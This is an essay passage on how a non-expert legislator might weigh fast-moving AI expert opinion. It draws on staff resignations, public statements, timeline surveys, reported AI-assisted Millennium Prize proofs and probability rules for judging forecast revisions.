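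Some readers were less charitable. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about the resignation, mentions a proposal that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. This disclosure would be useful, but it wouldn't always count against the person leaving. A critic who still owns a lot of shares stands to lose more money by speaking out than one who has sold them all.

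Employees who stay silent don't necessarily agree with their company. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that they gave few details, which could be because the agreements prevented it or because they had little to tell. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. According to 凤凰网, they worked on alignment and safety. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the information was, but the dismissals may well make other employees more cautious about speaking.

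### A call to leave and a statement to sign

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He doesn't work for any of these companies, so his essay adds no inside information. It shows that one of the field's most respected scientists has lost confidence in people's ability to make the companies safe from within. Someone could share all his fears and still reject his advice, as Hubinger seems to do by staying. Bengio also has a modest interest in people leaving, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory that could hire them.

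If many people followed his advice, later surveys of company staff would mean something different. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers are very worried and 200 of them leave. The share who are very worried falls from 30% to 12.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. A legislator who saw only the two percentages might conclude that the researchers had found new reasons for confidence.

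On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement whose signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among them. The organisers counted more than a thousand signatures within a week. In September, Fortune had reported Anthropic's general position that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

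Signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job. It shows that the person was willing to publicly endorse a short text that somebody else wrote, and most of the signatories had presumably never seen Anthropic's internal work. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, a thousand of them would again be about as informative as three independent judges. The variety of signatories is more impressive than their number, because they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, and those groups don't share many assumptions. Similarly, Pinker's signature is more informative than Tegmark's, because Pinker has long doubted that AI will destroy humanity and Tegmark has long warned that it might.

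But people with different assumptions may also sign for different reasons. A safety researcher may believe that Anthropic is likely to cause a catastrophe, while an accelerationist may only believe that its reputation for caution is undeserved. The thousand signatures are therefore better evidence that many people distrust Anthropic than that its models are dangerous. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause, which anyone can check directly.

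### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. For its second edition, published in February 2026, he and his colleagues summarised the research with advice from experts nominated by governments and international organisations. Those experts came from many countries, had different interests and could object to drafts, so the claims in the final report have survived more criticism than a statement that people can only sign or ignore.

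Bengio and colleagues describe wide agreement that AI systems have improved quickly, that their abilities are uneven, and that tests before release don't reliably show how a system will behave in use. They describe disagreement about how fast progress will continue, how AI will affect employment, and how likely people are to lose control of it. Experts thus agree mostly about what has been observed and disagree about extrapolations from it. This is roughly what one would expect from people who have good evidence of how AI systems behave but don't understand the mechanisms that produce the behavior.

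The advisers had still read mostly the same papers, and a text that so many people must accept tends to leave out or soften whatever one faction dislikes. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence of safety. The text was also finished before the Hugging Face break-in. But Bengio and colleagues don't recommend policies in it, so a legislator can rely on their summary of the evidence whether or not she agrees with him that people should quit.

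### Lewis and Yudkowsky on following the consensus

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should be modest about their own opinions and follow experts much further than most people do. Lewis thinks a person's own conviction should count no more than that of one other equally capable person.

In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons, but Adam's credence that a tree is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider, Oliver, who knows only this should settle on 0.6, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis argues that Adam should do the same. Adam would not be ignoring his own evidence about the leaves, because it is already included in his 0.8, and using it to move back up would count it twice.

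When two people disagree and one knows far more, Lewis thinks the other should defer almost entirely, just as somebody who can read an atomic clock learns nothing more about the time from a sundial. His rule is to find the people best placed to answer a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Anyone inclined to dismiss them as biased should ask "How are you better?", since the biases of professional economists, for example, may be just as common among amateurs. Someone who thinks she has an argument the experts have missed should show it to them and see whether they change their minds.

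Lewis wants people to follow an idealised consensus, correcting for any group's visible bias before averaging. This helps with shared errors only when the listener can see them. He argues for averaging using a model in which people's guesses scatter around the truth. If experts share a mistake, their guesses scatter around the wrong answer, and asking more experts only makes the listener more confident in that answer.

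Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, attacked this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argues that the reliability of a consensus depends on the incentives of the people behind it. Share prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it. He thinks officials at the Bank of Japan had no comparable incentive to get monetary policy right, so he felt justified in siding with outside economists who said the policy was too tight. He also writes that an ordinary light box didn't relieve his partner's severe winter depression. He couldn't find a study that had tried far more light, so he filled their home with bright bulbs, and she improved.

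Yudkowsky also doubts that modesty protects people from their own delusions, because a crank who has to decide who counts as an expert will get that wrong too. He adds that even if a dreamer can't tell that he is dreaming, someone who is awake may still be able to tell that he is awake. He would rather people think about the question itself, bet on their conclusions and learn from their mistakes.

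One person's recovery, with no comparison group, is weak evidence that the light helped, and people are more likely to remember the times they beat the experts than the times they didn't. But Yudkowsky is right to look at incentives, which differ greatly within AI. A researcher who exaggerates a public benchmark score may be found out within days, while one who is wrong about extinction by 2100 will probably never face consequences for it. By Yudkowsky's own standard, the legislator should trust a consensus about test results more than one about long-run risk.

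That doesn't entitle her to prefer her own guess about the risk. Testing the bulbs was cheap and quick, but she can't test the risk of extinction that way. Her incentives are no better than the researchers' and she knows less, so she has no good answer to Lewis's question. The experts are divided, and Lewis says to have little confidence in any answer when a field is divided. That rules out both Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster and the sceptics' near-certainty that there won't be one.

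## What should a non-expert conclude when expert opinion moves quickly?

AI researchers sometimes change their minds before a legislator has had time to act on what they told her. She could adopt their new opinion, go further in the same direction in case their opinion is still shifting, or decide that they never knew enough to be worth following. Recent history gives some support to each option.

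### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

AI Impacts, a research group, asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. In 2022, about 700 researchers took part, and their median date for a 50% chance of this was 2060. Fourteen months later, 2,778 researchers answered mostly the same questions. Their median was 2047, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

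The wording of the question made a bigger difference than those fourteen months. AI Impacts asked some participants when machines could carry out any occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 their median answer was 2116, down from 2164 the year before. An occupation consists of tasks, so this date should be close to the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Researchers with a settled view of when AI will overtake people would not give such different answers.

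Earlier surveys had moved the other way. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from experts they surveyed in 2012 and 2013. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2058 for a survey in 2016. When researchers resurveyed some of the same people in 2019, the group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The 2047 figure was therefore roughly the same as the estimate from ten years before, although the surveys had different respondents and definitions.

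### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer did. Soon afterwards he suggested 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

His reasons included the observations that a Google model could explain why a joke was funny and that the largest models knew far more than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. He also argued that a thousand copies of a model can each learn from different text and then pool what they have learned by sharing changes to their weights, whereas people have to explain things to one another slowly.

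Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That July he told a US Senate committee that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take only a few years or a couple of decades. The abilities of ChatGPT and its successors had surprised him. He also wrote that he had found it psychologically hard to accept that his life's work might be dangerous.

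Only part of this was new evidence. The models were new, but anyone could have made the argument about copying ten years earlier, and Bengio had known about the arguments for catastrophe before he took them seriously. The evidence was strong enough to make two very accomplished experts publicly reverse themselves, but Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, saw the same models and was not persuaded.

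### A prize problem falls early

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That summer the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks several hundred experts for forecasts every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report what the experts thought about AI solving one of these Millennium Prize Problems, or substantially helping to:

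| By the end of | Lower quarter at or below | Median | Upper quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

Experts with high forecasts often cited a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one. Those with low forecasts said such problems require deep new ideas and that language models only recombine what they have learned. One mathematician wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative work "at all".

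On 28 August 2026 OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing liquids can break down. Within 88 hours the agents proved that they can, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

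The panel's 10% for 2027 may still count as a good forecast. The question depends on reports from the Clay Institute, which doesn't treat a problem as solved until at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Some experts probably gave low figures for the same reason, so a legislator should check how a question will be settled before calling the answers wrong.

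The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the score at 94% by September 2026. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a Millennium-type problem was about 2054.

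### How mathematicians responded

Earlier in 2026, some specialists doubted that AI was anywhere near the Navier-Stokes problem. Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* describes a proof by three mathematicians that Google DeepMind's approach would almost certainly not carry over from frictionless fluids to real ones. "It doesn't look promising," said one of them, Vlad Vicol. They understood the method well, and their criticism of it may have been correct, but a sound reason why one method will fail is weak evidence that every method will. OpenAI used language-model agents, which are a quite different kind of AI.

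The proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. On the day of the announcement, Yates called it "Huge news, if true" and noted that experts still had to check that the formal theorem correctly stated the hypothesis (*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The next day, two organisations that support Lean endorsed the proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news (*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Mathematicians therefore accepted the result almost at once, but they did not understand it. Romero reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages and which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (*AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026).

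Some mathematicians had already changed their minds about the future of their profession. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in July, before either proof. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he worries the field is in jeopardy.

### Most of a year's progress in three weeks

LEAP surveyed its panel again in spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question about METR's time horizon, which is the length of the longest software tasks, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. The best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published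 a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase from 1.5 hours was 84% of the rise the experts had expected over more than eight months.

The panel also repeated a question from 2025 about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, given that AI progress exceeded many forecasts in the nine months between the two surveys.

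### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Experts have also expected too much of AI. In 2016 Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now," because he thought it obvious that AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still training radiologists in 2021, and many were short of them. Hinton later said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors and decide what to do about unclear results, so a program that reads scans well doesn't replace them.

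Makers of self-driving cars made similar mistakes. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided only 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States, according to the baseline LEAP gave its forecasters. The median expert on the panel expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland expected 2.2%, because companies have to build the cars and satisfy regulators city by city.

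AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent predictions, including Hinton's. By September 2026 it had settled five, and four of them had failed by predicting too much too soon. Yet Todd concludes that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies expected too little of the previous eighteen months. The ledger collects the most prominent predictions, which are usually bold, while Todd mostly looks at test scores and revenue. Someone who read only one of them would badly misjudge how experts go wrong.

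### Why a forecaster shouldn't expect her own revisions

Probability theory has a rule about changes of mind: a rational credence equals the average of the credences one expects to have later. Suppose an expert gives 20% to some event and is waiting for the result of an experiment. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the result will raise her credence to 60%, and an 80% chance that it will lower it to 10%. Those figures fit together, because

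$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.20$

The rule follows from the way probabilities add up. If $H$ is the event and $E$ is the favourable result, then

$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\neg E)\,P(H \mid \neg E)$

The left side is her credence now, and the right side is the average of her two possible later credences. If she expected that average to be 30%, she would already have reason to set her credence at 30%. She can be sure that her credence will change, but she can't rationally expect it to rise or fall on average.

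If experts' estimates rise survey after survey, and an outsider could have predicted each rise from the earlier ones, the experts are probably updating too slowly. Suppose their median credence in a claim goes from 20% to 30% to 40% over three yearly surveys. If a legislator has good reason to expect 50% next year, her own credence should already be about 50%.

An expert can, however, revise her view in the same direction several times without making a mistake. In the example, the expert will probably move down, but the rarer move up would be four times as large. Someone waiting for an event that might happen any day can rightly lower her credence a little every month that it doesn't happen.

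Predicted dates can also move when the forecaster's view hasn't changed. A forecaster who always gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving in the next year will put the median date about 13 or 14 years away, and that date will slip by a year for every year that passes without it. This may explain part of the history of AI forecasts. In a 1972 survey listed by AI Impacts, the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. In 2022, a later generation of forecasters said 2060.

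### Should the legislator move ahead of the experts?

The episodes give little support to a general habit of moving ahead of the experts. Someone who did so in 2019, when the recontacted researchers had just moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076, might have added another 14 years and arrived at 2090. The next two surveys gave 2060 and 2047. Someone who did so after the 2023 survey might have gone from 2047 to 2034. In spring 2026, the LEAP experts' median for artificial general intelligence was 2050, though they used a different definition and their median assumed that it arrives before 2100. Anyone who had moved ahead of the car makers in 2016 would have expected driverless taxis everywhere by about 2019.

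The forecasting website Metaculus gives a neat example from mathematics. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when AI will settle a Millennium problem on its own and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median was December 2033 in January 2025, August 2035 on Metaculus that August and December 2035 in June 2026. Following the trend would have meant expecting an even later date less than three months before OpenAI's proof. (Fewer than twenty people had made forecasts, and peer review takes time, so the question was never a close match for the event.)

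The case for moving ahead of the experts is stronger on test scores. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated them, the LEAP experts did too in 2025, and METR's result was nearly a third case in 2026. The organisers chose these questions before anyone knew the answers, which guards against the serious risk of picking episodes afterwards. If experts correctly give 10% to each of twenty unrelated events, there is an 88% chance that at least one will happen, and people will remember that one. The mathematics episode is famous now partly because it was such a surprise.

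Several misses can also come from one mistake. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that most of his forecasts were too low because they assumed it might slow down again. He says they improved after he corrected this at the end of 2025. If other experts have made the same correction, a legislator who also adjusts their forecasts will be correcting for the same mistake twice.

She could reasonably expect next year's test scores to be somewhat above the experts' median forecast until a round of forecasts shows that the bias has gone. She has no similar reason to expect faster change than they do in driverless cars, hospitals or employment. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on jobs or economic output by now.

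### What a sudden change says about the earlier opinion

When experts move quickly, one reading is that they are doing their job, since people who never changed their minds after GPT-4 or the Riemann proof would be poor guides. The other is that their earlier confidence had no good basis, so their new confidence may not have one either. The rule about expected revisions helps to separate these readings. If a rational person's credence is $p$, the chance that it will ever rise to $q$ or more is at most

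$\frac{p}{q}$

Someone who gives a claim a 5% probability should therefore have no more than a one in ten chance of ever raising it to 50%. One such jump could be bad luck, but if experts in a field make them often, they were too sure of themselves before.

The shift in the AI Impacts surveys is smaller by this measure than it sounds. A researcher who gave a 50% chance by 2060 might also have given 35% by 2047 (an invented figure). Moving the median date to 2047 means raising that 35% to 50%, which a rational person could easily do after a year like 2023. The gap between the answers about tasks and occupations casts much more doubt on the forecasts, because new evidence can't explain it. It suggests that neither 2060 nor 2047 was ever accurate to within a decade.

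In mathematics, the second reading fits some opinions better than others. An expert who gave a 20% chance by 2030 had left plenty of room for surprise, but one who said that the current kind of AI could not do creative mathematics was making a claim about what the mechanism allows, and nobody understands the mechanism well enough to know that.

Neither reading gives the legislator a reason to go back to her own first guess. If experts had no good basis for saying that human-level AI was 40 years away, that doesn't mean it is 5 or 100 years away. An estimate that has just moved by thirteen years could move back as far, so she should use the new one but put a wider range around it.

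### Telling new evidence from fashion

Experts who change their views because they learned something can usually say what it was, and other people can check that it happened before the change. Google DeepMind's researchers turned away from sparse autoencoders after the method lost a test they had expected it to win. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead publish the model behind their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and say which data and methods have changed since the previous update. Their dates became only slightly earlier in August. When an expert mainly cites Hinton's worry as the reason for a new view, a legislator learns more about Hinton's influence than about AI.

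New evidence also affects some questions more than others. The Riemann proof should greatly change opinions about mathematics but barely affect opinions about household robots. Eliezer Yudkowsky treats it as a long-expected warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, but Williams points out that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. An expert who changes every forecast by the same amount after one event is probably reacting to a mood rather than to the evidence.

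It helps to look at individual forecasts as well as the average, and they don't seem to show a mass shift in opinion. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's importance in both 2025 and 2026, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point, 11% lowered it by more than a point, and the rest changed it by a point or less.

Fashions often reverse, and too much movement back and forth is a warning sign. For a rational person who starts with a credence of $p$, the squares of all her later changes should add up, on average, to no more than

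$p(1 - p)$

If an expert starts at 20% and updates rationally, the squared changes in their forecast should add up to at most 0.16 on average (0.2 × 0.8). An expert who goes from 20% to 60%, back to 20% and then to 60% again has reached 0.48, three times that limit. One such history could be bad luck, but a whole field that behaves this way is overreacting to news.

Sometimes expert opinion appears to move only because the survey question has changed. In its first report, LEAP said that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description in 2030. An expert could be almost certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to disagree. If a later survey had asked for the probability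 of rapid progress, the figure might have changed without any expert changing their mind. LEAP corrected its wording.

### How long a statement stays usable

The speed of these changes suggests rough limits on how long a non-expert can rely on an expert's statement. The periods below are judgements, and a major new model can shorten most of them.

| Statement | Usable for | What would end it sooner |
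|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof is correct | Indefinitely | A fault in the checker or the formal statement |
| This model can do a task | As long as people use that model | A change to the model or the software around it |
| No model can do a task | A few months | A new model or a better setup |
| This mechanism exists inside a model | Until the company replaces the model | A failed attempt to repeat the finding |
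| Models will reach a certain score by a certain date | About six months | A result close to the forecast, as in May 2026 |
| Human-level AI will arrive around a certain year | About a year | A large shift when the same people answer again |
| The chance of catastrophe is a certain percentage | About a year | An event the expert had said would change the figure |

Claims that no model can do a particular task become outdated fastest, as the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. A risk estimate may stay the same for longer, but mainly because few events could test it.

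The reasons behind a forecast often stay useful for longer than the number. Mayland's point that companies must build driverless cars and win over regulators city by city will still matter after his 2.2% figure is out of date. A legislator who keeps a file of expert statements should record the date, the model, the exact question and anything the expert said would change their mind.
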